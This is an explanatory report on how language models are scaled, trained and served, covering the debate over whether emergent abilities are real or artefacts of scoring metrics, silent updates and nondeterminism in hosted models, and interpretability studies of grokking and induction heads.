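# Emergent capabilities, model collapse and behaviour change in deployed language models: the evidence and what it means for monitoring

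## How language models are scaled, trained and changed after release

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, it produces an answer one fragment at a time. Coding assistants, many customer-service tools and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Researchers have claimed that some abilities appear suddenly as developers build larger models, that models get worse when developers train them on text that other models wrote, and that a model hosted by a company can start to behave differently after release, sometimes while its name stays the same. Judging these claims requires some knowledge of how developers build a model and how a company then serves it to users.

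### Tokens, parameters and loss

The fragments are called tokens. A token can be a word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or a space, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. At each step the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) uses the example of a toy customer-service program with only four possible next tokens: look up the order (probability 0.637), escalate the case (0.202), ask for clarification (0.142) and deny the request (0.019). Software selects one token and appends it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation on the longer text.

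Parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside the model that determine those scores. A large model has billions or trillions of them, all set randomly at the start. Training runs the model over existing text, compares its probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more probable. Developers don't enter facts or rules of grammar by hand. According to an explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, they therefore find out what a model can do by testing it after training.

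Loss measures how far off the predictions are. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. In the toy case, the loss is about 0.45 if the next token was "look up the order" and about 4 if it was "deny the request". Researchers report the average loss over a large body of text that the model has not seen, and lower is better.

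Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. A common estimate, used in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025), is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

### Scaling laws and task scores

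A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as parameters, data or compute grow. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), an early systematic study, reported such trends over more than seven orders of magnitude in scale. A usual form for compute is

L(C) = L₀ + a · C⁻ᵇ

where C is compute, L₀ is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to the models they have already trained.

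In a made-up example, the floor is 1.70, the exponent b is 0.05, and a small model has a loss of 2.70, so 1.00 of its loss is avoidable. As compute grows, the loss falls smoothly but by small amounts. Ten times the compute brings it to 2.59, and a thousand times brings it to 2.41. Halving the avoidable part, to reach a loss of 2.20, takes about a million times the compute.

The curve is not guaranteed to continue. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a scaling law can summarise what researchers observe without fully explaining what causes it. Predictions also depend on the formula chosen. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) fits a power law with no floor to ordinary language models and finds that it holds approximately over the budgets tested. Power laws with and without a floor can be hard to tell apart over a limited range, but far outside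 that range, the one with a floor levels off while the other heads towards zero.

Users care about how well a model performs tasks, though, and researchers measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Under exact match, a strict rule, an answer is right only if every token is right. Models with lower loss generally do better on benchmarks, but there are two reasons why a scaling law for loss does not predict benchmark scores.

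The loss is an average over all kinds of text. If sums make up one token in ten thousand, a model could go from failing completely at them to getting them all right (a loss of 3 falling to 0 on those tokens), and its overall loss would drop by only 0.0003, too little to see on the curve. A score also depends on how the probabilities of single tokens translate into a judgement of a whole answer, which the scaling law does not describe. In CSET's example of three-digit addition, loss fell smoothly with scale, while the score on these sums stayed low and then jumped.

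### Two stages of training, and where synthetic data enters

The training described so far is called pre-training. It uses a very large and varied body of text, much of it from the web, and produces a model that can continue almost any text but has no particular tendency to be helpful. Given a question, the model might respond with another question, as if continuing a list of exam questions.

Post-training turns the pre-trained model into a usable assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training it on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, human raters, another model or an automatic check (such as whether a program passes its tests) scores them, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more probable. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), has students take a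 small chatbot through tokenization, pre-training, mid-training with supervised fine-tuning, and deployment. The distinction between pre-training and post-training matters for forecasting because the usual scaling laws describe pre-training loss, and post-training can change what a model does on a task in ways those laws don't describe. It also matters after release because a company can post-train a model further and serve the new weights under the old name.

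Synthetic data, meaning training text that a model produced wholly or in part, can enter training at either stage. Developers generate some of it on purpose, such as by having a model write mathematics problems or rephrase web pages in a cleaner style. They also train one model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation, to get a cheaper model with some of the same abilities. In July 2026 OpenAI's *Changelog* announced GPT-Realtime-2.1 mini, a distilled voice model. Developers also collect some synthetic data unintentionally when they gather text from the web, because people wrote some of those pages with a chatbot. Developers know which text they generated on purpose and can check or discard it, but machine-written web pages are seldom labelled, so their share of a training set is hard to know.

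### What a user reaches

Customers of a hosted model send text to an endpoint, an address at which a provider serves the model to other programs, and do not handle the weights themselves. Many other components sit between the endpoint and the model, and the deployed system includes all of these parts. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) divide the changes a provider can make to the deployed system into a model layer, a system layer, and a surface layer, where the chatbot and the programming interface may differ.

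The lowest layer of a deployed language model is its weights, and the next is the numerical precision at which they are stored. A provider can store each weight with fewer binary digits, which saves memory and slightly changes the results, so two companies can serve the same weights differently. Abraham and Bucknall found that Together AI, a hosting company, served OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-120b in a four-bit format, while its competitor Groq did not disclose the precision it used for the same model.

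The system prompt is a set of instructions that the provider places before the user's text. Filters are separate programs that check the model's input and output. Microsoft's Azure service filters content by default for OpenAI models that OpenAI's own interface serves without this filtering, so a request to the same model can be blocked on one service and answered on the other. OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, can also stop a conversation for review.

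Routing decides which model, or which version of it, handles a request. The reasoning effort setting controls how much intermediate working the model generates before its answer. Lowering it would save the provider money but probably lose some accuracy on hard problems. The serving software prepares the input, groups requests together and carries out the arithmetic, and faults in it can make the model seem worse. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed an image encoding bug that had degraded both models' understanding of images. The models' names did not change, and OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

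An outsider sees only the answers. When those change, any of these components could be the cause.

### Snapshots and aliases

Providers offer two kinds of model name. A snapshot, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, is meant to refer to one fixed version. An alias, such as gpt-5, is a name that the provider can point at newer versions. The Chinese developer DeepSeek moved its alias deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months, by Abraham and Bucknall's count. A program that calls an alias can therefore start using a different model even if its owner has changed nothing.

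A model's name does not reliably show whether the underlying model can change. OpenAI describes chat-latest as a snapshot but states that it will regularly update the underlying model, and it did so in June, August and October 2026. Anthropic, by contrast, has used undated names since its Claude 4.6 generation for versions that it documents as fixed. Only two of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined published a list of which snapshot each alias currently refers to.

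A true snapshot keeps a model's weights fixed, but the filters and serving software around them can still change. The provider can also withdraw the snapshot. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company gave developers six months' notice on 2 June 2026 that it would remove several older image models.

Providers announce many changes publicly. For example, OpenAI's release notes record an update to GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May 2026, under the same name, in both ChatGPT and the API. A silent update is a change that materially affects behaviour but that the provider does not publicly tie to a named version and date.

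### Why an unchanged model gives different answers

A model can give different answers to the same question even when nothing has changed. The most common reason is sampling. The software usually draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, so in the toy case the model will escalate the refund dispute about one time in five.

A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. The software divides every token's score by the temperature T before converting the scores into probabilities. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, the most probable token has a probability of 0.637 at T = 1, which rises to 0.869 at T = 0.5 and falls to 0.453 at T = 2. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token. Once two runs differ in a single token, they continue from different texts, and their outputs may become very different.

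Language models often give different answers to the same prompt at temperature zero, the setting that should make their output repeatable. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an unchanged model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

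The cause was rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers slightly affects the total. A server handles customers' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order of addition. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a difference in the last digit can change which one the model picks. With software that kept the order the same for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

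That remedy slows SGLang, a widely used serving program, by about 34% on average, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) finds that the type of processor and the batch size also shift measured performance at a precision that many providers use. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that, with sampling switched on, the effect is significant for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible near 0 or 1. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) treats nondeterminism as a continuing problem for anyone who reruns fixed tests assuming that the same input gives the same output. Some customers cannot turn sampling off, because OpenAI does not let them set the temperature of GPT-6 Astra.

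### The three claims

The claim about emergence is that larger models have some capabilities that smaller models lack and that extrapolation from the smaller models did not predict. The failure of prediction is essential to the claim, because every ability of a language model is "emergent" in the looser, undisputed sense that it comes from training and no programmer wrote it. Evidence for the claim would be a forecast, fitted to small models and recorded in advance, that the larger model exceeded by far more than the forecast's stated error. A forecast that came true would be evidence against the claim for that capability. One failed forecast is weaker evidence than one successful forecast, because a better method might have succeeded.

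Model collapse is a claimed decline in quality or diversity across a series of models, each trained wholly or partly on the output of earlier ones. Researchers disagree about how much decline, and what kind, counts as collapse. An experiment would support the claim if it varied only the share of generated text and found that later models predicted human writing worse, or produced a narrower range of text, with the gap widening at each generation. A gap that stayed small however many generations were trained would count against it. Either result holds only for models whose training data is chosen the same way, particularly in whether human-written text is kept.

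Behaviour drift is a systematic change over time in how a deployed system answers the same inputs, for better or worse. It certainly happens, because companies announce such changes, but it is unclear how large the changes are, how often they do harm and how many go unannounced. Sampling and rounding can make the same system answer the same question differently, so a single answer from March that differs from one in June does not show drift. Drift is shown when answers from the two dates clearly differ more than repeated answers from the same date do. If a large enough set of questions shows no such difference, any drift on those questions is too small for the test to detect. The test cannot identify which component of the system caused a change.

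The evidence on emergence comes from benchmark comparisons across model sizes, training experiments that test for real thresholds, and forecasts recorded before a model existed. The evidence on collapse comes from mathematical results for simplified models, controlled experiments with language models, and measurements of generated text on the web. The evidence on drift comes from repeated tests of hosted models, companies' own fault reports, and fine-tuning experiments that show how a change aimed at one behaviour can alter others.

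## Benchmark comparisons across model sizes, and the argument that the metric creates the jump

Most of the dispute over emergence goes back to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). In it, Wei, Tay and colleagues gathered results for models of different sizes and looked for tasks on which the small models did no better than guessing and the large ones did much better. The definition of emergence given earlier, an ability that smaller models lack and that extrapolation from them did not predict, is essentially theirs. The paper has more than 5,500 citations, according to *Emergence* (2025), a review of the idea across the sciences.

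### Where scores left chance

The comparisons use few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples followed by a new problem. The model continues the text, with no change to its weights. For each task, Wei and colleagues plotted each model's score against its training compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale. Their eight main graphs cover five model families from 2020 to 2022: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla.

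GPT-3 models scored close to zero on arithmetic with two- or three-digit numbers until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations (13 billion parameters), and LaMDA models did so until about 10²³ operations (68 billion parameters). On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, no GPT-3, Gopher or Chinchilla model trained with about 10²² operations or fewer beat guessing on average. The largest model in each family, trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ operations, clearly did.

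Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, is probably the best case for the claim. GPT-3 and Chinchilla stayed at chance even at their largest sizes, and GPT-3's developers suspected that the architecture or training objective was the cause. PaLM beat chance at 2.5 × 10²⁴ training operations without the redesign they had suggested. People who knew GPT-3 well had therefore extrapolated wrongly from its flat results, though informally and with no stated margin of error.

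Many more examples come from BIG-bench, a suite of over 200 tasks contributed by many researchers. Its creators, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), proposed a measure of "breakthroughness" for tasks on which scores jumped at some model size. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), lists detecting figures of speech and a modified form of arithmetic among the tasks that rated highly. According to the survey, the BIG-bench researchers also noticed that the jumps disappeared when they gave partial credit, so the main objection to emergence dates from when it was first observed.

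Two of Wei's co-authors sorted BIG-bench's tasks by hand into those on which performance jumped as models grew, those on which it improved smoothly and those on which no model beat chance. *137 emergent abilities of large language models* (Wei, 2022) lists 67 BIG-bench tasks with a jump, 25 of them only with the largest PaLM model. Performance improved smoothly on nearly sixty others. The sorting took judgement, and researchers did not always agree. Srivastava and colleagues had rated a task about the periodic table as a breakthrough, but Wei and colleagues list it among the smooth ones.

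The total of 137 also overstates the amount of independent evidence. It includes 51 MMLU subjects counted separately, and for 44 of them the jump occurs between the same two models, the 7-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Chinchilla.

### Gaps between the points

The larger Chinchilla model used about 66 times the training compute of the smaller one, and DeepMind trained none in between. Gopher has four sizes, and the largest two, at 7 and 280 billion parameters, are about 43 times apart in compute. GPT-3 has eight sizes but none between 13 and 175 billion parameters. If a score rose steadily across gaps this large, the graph would look the same as if it had jumped at one particular size.

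LaMDA's thirteen sizes allow a finer comparison, but Google did not train them all on the same amount of data. It trained the 29-billion-parameter version on 132 billion tokens and the 137-billion-parameter version on 674 billion. A jump between those two could come from the extra parameters, the extra data or both.

Comparisons between families are even harder to interpret because each developer chose its own training text and architecture. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, the PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion stayed near it, although PaLM had used less compute than either. Wei and colleagues suggest that the cause may be PaLM's larger share of code and multilingual text, or the way it splits numbers into digits. Nobody had tested these explanations separately, which would have required training several very expensive models.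 Wei and colleagues accept that the model size at which an ability appears is not fixed. A threshold found in one family therefore can't be applied to another, which seriously limits the use of these graphs as a warning system.

### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that the jump can come from the scoring rule while the model improves gradually. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and suppose that errors in different tokens are independent. For an answer of L tokens (L is a length here, not a loss), the chance of getting every token right is p multiplied by itself L times:

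chance of an exact match ≈ pᴸ

Loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, so if loss falls smoothly as models grow, p rises smoothly. The results for a ten-token answer are as follows.

| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Wrong tokens expected | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

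A model that improves from 0.5 to 0.9 makes 80% fewer errors within its answers, but it still gets about two in three answers wrong. Under exact match, a long series of models can therefore improve steadily while their scores stay near zero.

The formula predicts the best-known example well. Berti and colleagues report that GPT-3 scored 1% on three-digit addition with about 7 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. If pᴸ is right and the loss follows a power law without a floor, the negative logarithm of the score should also follow a power law. Extending that power law from the two smaller models predicts a score of about 79% for the largest. The match is partly luck, since an unrounded score of 0.5% or 1.5% instead of 1% would have given 87% or 71%. But even 71% is much higher than most people would guess from 1% and 8%.

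Small test sets make a jump look sharper. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% has about an 82% chance of failing all 200 questions in a test, which gives it the same score as a model with no ability. The test would need about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of recording at least one success. The BIG-bench task on logical arguments, which Wei and colleagues count as emergent, has only 32 questions.

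Multiple-choice tests need a separate explanation, because the answer is usually a single token and pᴸ equals p when L is 1. Wei and colleagues had made this point themselves, and five of their eight main graphs show classification tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice scoring is discontinuous, because the model earns the point only if the right option gets the highest probability. With two options, raising the probability of the right one from 0.49 to 0.51 takes the model from no credit to full credit. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the right answer, would fall only from 0.26 to 0.24.

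The scoring threshold explains a jump on a single question better than a jump on a whole test. If different questions crossed the threshold at different model sizes, the total score would still rise gradually. The total jumps only if many questions cross at about the same size, and the threshold doesn't explain why they would.

### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues first re-scored answers to two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems from four GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Under exact match, scores jumped when the answer had four or five digits. The researchers then scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens they would have to add, delete or replace to correct each answer. On that measure the models improved smoothly. When the researchers generated more test questions, every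 model scored above chance, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as pᴸ implies.

Berti and colleagues object that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic, because a model that answers 2724 to a sum whose answer is 9724 is only one edit away but wrong by 7,000. That is a fair criticism, but Schaeffer and colleagues used edit distance only to see whether the models' outputs changed gradually. Berti and colleagues also object that the graph of the larger test plots accuracy on a logarithmic scale, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look gentle. The small number of models is a bigger weakness. The last two differ in size by a factor of 26, and neither the smooth line nor the jumps it was meant to explain have any data points between them.

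For their second test, Schaeffer and colleagues surveyed BIG-bench's results, reasoning that if models really gained abilities suddenly, the jumps should appear under any reasonable metric. They found possible jumps under at most 5 of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics. In Wei's hand-made list, jumps appeared under 4 of the 39, and two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice scoring, accounted for more than 92% of those jumps.

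The figure of 5 depends on a strict cut-off. The researchers divided the range of a family's scores by the typical step between neighbouring sizes and, according to Berti and colleagues, counted only results above 100. A family of four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get 8.5. On a percentage scale, no task whose typical step is one point or more can pass 100, however large its final leap. The hand-made list does not have this problem, so the 92% is better evidence. Its strength depends on how many BIG-bench results use those two metrics, since a metric that most tasks share will also account for most of the jumps.

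Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at tasks on which LaMDA's performance had jumped under multiple-choice scoring and found that the jumps vanished under the Brier score. Berti and colleagues counted three tasks in this comparison, one of which had shown no jump under the original metric either.

In the third test, researchers deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. Among small networks that compress and rebuild photographs, larger ones made steadily smaller errors. When the researchers instead counted only the photographs rebuilt with an error below a chosen cut-off, an "ability" appeared suddenly as network size increased. Networks that classify handwritten characters showed a similar jump when the researchers gave credit only for classifying every image in a group correctly. These experiments show that the choice of metric alone can create a jump,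 but they can't show that it did so in GPT-3 or PaLM.

A jump under BLEU, a partial-credit metric that compares runs of one to four words in generated text with a reference text, is weak evidence against the mirage argument. Wei and colleagues re-scored three BIG-bench tasks with metrics such as BLEU, and the jumps remained. Berti and colleagues cite a jump in French-to-English translation under BLEU as evidence of real emergence. But Schaeffer and colleagues show with simulations that BLEU is itself a sharp metric. It multiplies the matches for runs of different lengths together, so a short text with no matching run of four words can score zero even if most of its words are right.

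Loss is a better measure of progress here than the benchmark score, and Wei and colleagues measured it for LaMDA on six BIG-bench tasks. It improved across the small models whose scores were still at chance, which supports Schaeffer and colleagues' argument that the metric creates the jump. On the three tasks that required the model to write an answer, however, loss also started to fall faster at about the model size where the score began to rise sharply. The scoring rule hid real early progress on these tasks, but it may not account for the whole jump.

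Schaeffer's public statements went further than the paper. He told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that "the mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper states that some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages and that it does not rule out real ones.

### What a smoother score leaves open

For many purposes the whole answer has to be right. A bank transfer with one wrong digit is useless, and so is a program that doesn't run. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a blog post replying to the mirage argument, compares this to an athlete training to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump grows gradually, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises from almost zero to almost certain over a short stretch of training. Long chains of reasoning are similar, since one bad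 step can ruin everything after it. If the concern is what people can do with a model, the sharp curve is often the relevant one, even if the choice of metric produces it.

Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is stronger against the other half of the definition, that the jump was unpredictable, because a forecaster can extrapolate the smooth curve underneath it. But they found their smooth curves after the large models existed, when they already knew which tasks to look at and could choose a metric that suited them. The calculation for three-digit addition above has the same flaw, so neither is a forecast recorded in advance. Windows on Theory adds that people often don't know how to break a complex task into simpler parts until a model has solved it, so an accurate forecast of loss may not reveal which new tasks the next model will manage.

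The formula pᴸ also assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they are not, but defend the formula as an approximation that gives curves of the right general shape. The error can be large in either direction. For example, a model might give ten-token answers and get 90% of tokens right. If the errors are independent, 35% of its answers are fully correct. If the errors all fall in the same 10% of answers because those questions are harder, 90% are fully correct.

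The opposite case matters more for emergence, because averaging over tokens can make a real, abrupt change in ability look like modest progress. Imagine sums with ten-digit answers, where a model always gets nine digits right but gets the tenth, which depends on a carry, right only one time in ten. On average 91% of its tokens are right, but only 10% of its answers are. If a larger model suddenly learned to carry, exact match would jump from 10% to 100%, while the per-token average would rise from 91% to 100%. So neither a smooth per-token average nor a jump in exact match is enough to establish whether the ability changed suddenly.

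Some thresholds remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports a threshold on MMLU under both accuracy and the Brier score. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) finds that models differing only in their random starting point still fall into separate clusters under a continuous score.

Sun and Wang (2025), whose work Berti and colleagues summarise, found no sharp transitions in larger samples of models. They analysed two sets from a public leaderboard, one of 1,186 models and the other of 4,569, and scores changed gradually with size on all twelve benchmarks. On a few of the harder benchmarks, scores even declined among the largest models. This is a much broader sample than the five families of 2022, but averaging over thousands of models could hide jumps within families. If every family had a sharp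 jump at a different size, the average would still change gradually.

### In-context learning as the common cause

Few-shot prompting only helps a model that can learn a task from the examples in its prompt, a skill called in-context learning. In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models Just In-Context Learning?*, Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) asked whether this skill could explain the many abilities on lists like Wei's. Berti and colleagues report that Lu's team tested models from the GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon families on 22 tasks, and separated the effect of examples in the prompt from that of instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions.

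Without examples, the models did only slightly better than guessing and showed no emergent abilities on 20 of the 22 tasks. The exceptions were a test of facts about Hinduism, which requires only memory, and a test of grammar using nonsense words, which requires a sense of linguistic form. Lu and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is essential to the abilities others had called emergent, and that instruction tuning improves performance in general without producing genuine reasoning.

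This does not contradict the 2022 graphs, which all came from prompts with examples. It would explain why performance on so many unrelated tasks jumped at similar model sizes, and would leave one unexpected change to account for instead of dozens. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, summarise the argument as a claim that in-context learning itself improves predictably with size. A forecaster would still have to work out which tasks a given level of in-context learning makes possible.

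The finding is also dated. Berti and colleagues doubt that it applies to models such as OpenAI's o3, which scored 87.7% on a set of PhD-level science questions. A high score alone isn't enough to tell where an ability came from, and researchers would have to repeat the comparison on newer models to find out. But users now ask assistants hard questions without giving any worked examples and often get correct answers, so it is no longer fair to say that the best models perform almost at random without them.

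### Other meanings of emergence

Part of the disagreement is about what "emergent" means. Van Duijn and colleagues still introduce emergent abilities to students as capabilities that appear suddenly, and then present Schaeffer and colleagues' objection. Other researchers use "emergent" for anything a model can do that its developers did not specifically train it to do. In complexity science, the study of systems with many interacting parts, the term has an older and stricter meaning that does not require suddenness.

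Krakauer and colleagues, who work in that field, give fluids as an example. A physicist could in principle follow every molecule in a river, but a few quantities such as pressure and total mass are enough to predict the flow. Those quantities are emergent because they allow a much shorter description that still predicts what the system will do. For a language model, the equivalent would be a compact mechanism inside the network that explains an ability without reference to billions of individual weights. They list five signs of emergence, at least some of which should be present:

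- a new internal organisation as the system grows, with a simpler description
- a rapid change of phase that leads to a new organisation
- compressed internal representations that the system actually uses
- a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities
- the use of what the system learned on one task to solve different ones

Benchmark scores alone can't establish emergence. Krakauer and colleagues apply a stricter standard to language models than to fluids because training adjusts every weight individually, using an enormous amount of human knowledge. They call this "knowledge-in" emergence, whereas in "knowledge-out" emergence complex patterns arise from simple parts following simple rules. Nobody would call a computer program emergent because it suddenly worked when the programmer added the last line. They also reject the comparison with water freezing, because temperature is a single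 quantity, while the "scale" of a language model stands for a vast collection of texts and weights that all affect one another.

One of the better candidates for emergence that Krakauer and colleagues discuss involves no increase in scale. Researchers trained a small model only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. Krakauer and colleagues consider even this example unproven, because other work suggests that the representation is a large collection of separate rules of thumb and there is only weak evidence that the model uses it to choose moves.

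An ability can be emergent in one sense and not the other. A developer might forecast a model's arithmetic score to the nearest percentage point and later find a compact adding mechanism inside it, which would make the ability emergent by Krakauer and colleagues' definition but not by Wei and colleagues'. An ability that nobody predicted could also turn out to rest on many memorised cases, and then it would meet only Wei and colleagues' definition.

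The philosopher Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues instead that these abilities are genuinely emergent and that people arguing over metrics miss this. In his view, the abilities arise from the cooperation of very many simple units, and nobody can derive their joint behaviour from the behaviour of each unit. He cites an experiment in which changing a single starting weight by about one part in ten billion altered the trained network as much as redrawing all the starting weights. This is good evidence that nobody can predict the details of a particular network, but we can infer little from it about benchmark scores, because networks with quite different weights can perform equally well. If tiny differences at the start usually led to large differences in overall performance, the smooth scaling laws for loss would not exist.

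## Training experiments that look for real thresholds

Researchers who train their own models can test for thresholds more directly than those who compare finished models from different companies. They can keep the training text the same, choose the model sizes, and save copies of a model (checkpoints) throughout training to see when a capability appears.

### Models compared at equal loss

A small model trained on a lot of text can reach the same pre-training loss as a larger model trained on less. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues tested whether models with the same loss do equally well on tasks. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 models with 300 million to 6 billion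 parameters on at most 500 billion tokens of the same text.

On 12 benchmarks, half in English and half in Chinese, models with the same loss scored about the same whatever their size. On eight of them, which test trivia, reading comprehension, common sense and what pronouns refer to, scores improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the GSM8K mathematics word problems in English and in translation. On these, no model did better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores climbed gradually. A forecaster who extrapolated from the flat scores above that loss would have missed the improvement.

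The bend remained on MMLU and C-Eval when the researchers replaced accuracy with the probability of the right option or with the Brier score. Their Brier score adds up the squared errors on all four options, so a model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, while one that is always certain of option A averages 1.5. Neither score requires any knowledge of the subject, so Du and colleagues count only scores below 0.75 as progress. They object on the same grounds to Schaeffer and colleagues' BIG-bench comparison, in which the Brier score seemed to remove the jumps. They calculate that only the largest model in that comparison did better than guessing, though they had to assume how Schaeffer's team had scaled the score. This weakens one of the tests behind the mirage argument. But Du and colleagues did not try a continuous metric on GSM8K, where scoring multi-step problems by exact match could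 produce a flat stretch by itself.

A threshold in loss would explain why the model size at which an ability appears differs so much between families. Meta's LLaMA with 13 billion parameters can beat GPT-3 with 175 billion on MMLU because Meta trained it on more and better-filtered text. The threshold of 2.2 does not apply to other models, since loss also depends on the vocabulary and the training text. Only three training runs crossed it, and the 28 smaller models all stayed near chance on those four benchmarks. Loss also predicted scores across sizes in two public model families, LLaMA and Pythia, but the data needed to test for a threshold was not available for either.

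The loss also doesn't show what the models learned when it reached 2.2. They probably didn't learn to answer multiple-choice questions or use examples in the prompt at that point, because scores on RACE, one of the reading tests, improved from the start, and RACE requires both. Du and colleagues suggest that the four benchmarks are harder, which may be true but doesn't identify what the models learned.

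### What forms inside the network

For a few small tasks, researchers have worked out the mechanism behind a jump. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of the network used in language models, to add on a 113-hour clock, where 100 + 50 makes 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for 40,000 passes. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

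The finished network adds two numbers, a and b, by rotation:

1. It converts each number into an angle on a circle.
2. It combines the two angles into the angle of a + b, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), where w sets how far each step of one turns the circle. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is right.
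4. It adds up the results for five values of w and picks the answer with the highest total.

A single slow rotation would leave neighbouring answers almost tied. If the five values of w that this network used are weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer one too high scores about −2. The network's performance fell to chance when the researchers removed these five frequencies, and improved slightly when they removed all the others.

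Because they knew the mechanism, Nanda and colleagues could measure its growth at earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss is the network's loss with only the five key frequencies left in, so it measures how well the rotation method works alone. Excluded loss is the loss with those five removed, so it measures how well the network does without that method. Both changed steadily before accuracy jumped. The network first memorised the training pairs, then gradually built the rotation method alongside them. Accuracy jumped in the final phase, when weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights, removed the memorised answers. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), noise from those answers had badly hampered the general method until then.

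These measures could not have given a warning at the time, because the researchers had to study the finished network to find the five frequencies. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal workings, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) find that nearly all the evidence for such early signs is retrospective.

The best-known mechanism of this kind in language models is the induction head. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head finds an earlier place where the current token appeared and copies what came next, so after A B C A B it predicts C. It normally depends on a head in an earlier layer that links each token to the one before it.

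*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) measured in-context learning as the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th. The difference becomes more negative as a model makes better use of the extra text. In the models studied, this difference changed sharply between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, while induction heads were forming. The total loss showed only a small bump.

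To test whether the heads caused the change, the researchers altered the architecture so that a single layer could form an induction head. One-layer models, which normally never go through the change, then did, and two-layer models went through it earlier. This is stronger evidence than the heads and the change appearing at the same time, because the researchers controlled whether the heads could form. The sudden change may still be the sum of gradual ones. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which many heads slowly became induction heads and their combined effect produced a sharp transition.

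The heads and the ability appeared together here, which leaves little time for a warning. But Barez and colleagues also review work on models trained to fill in missing words, where attention patterns that follow sentence structure formed before scores on a grammar test improved. Suppressing those patterns delayed the improvement.

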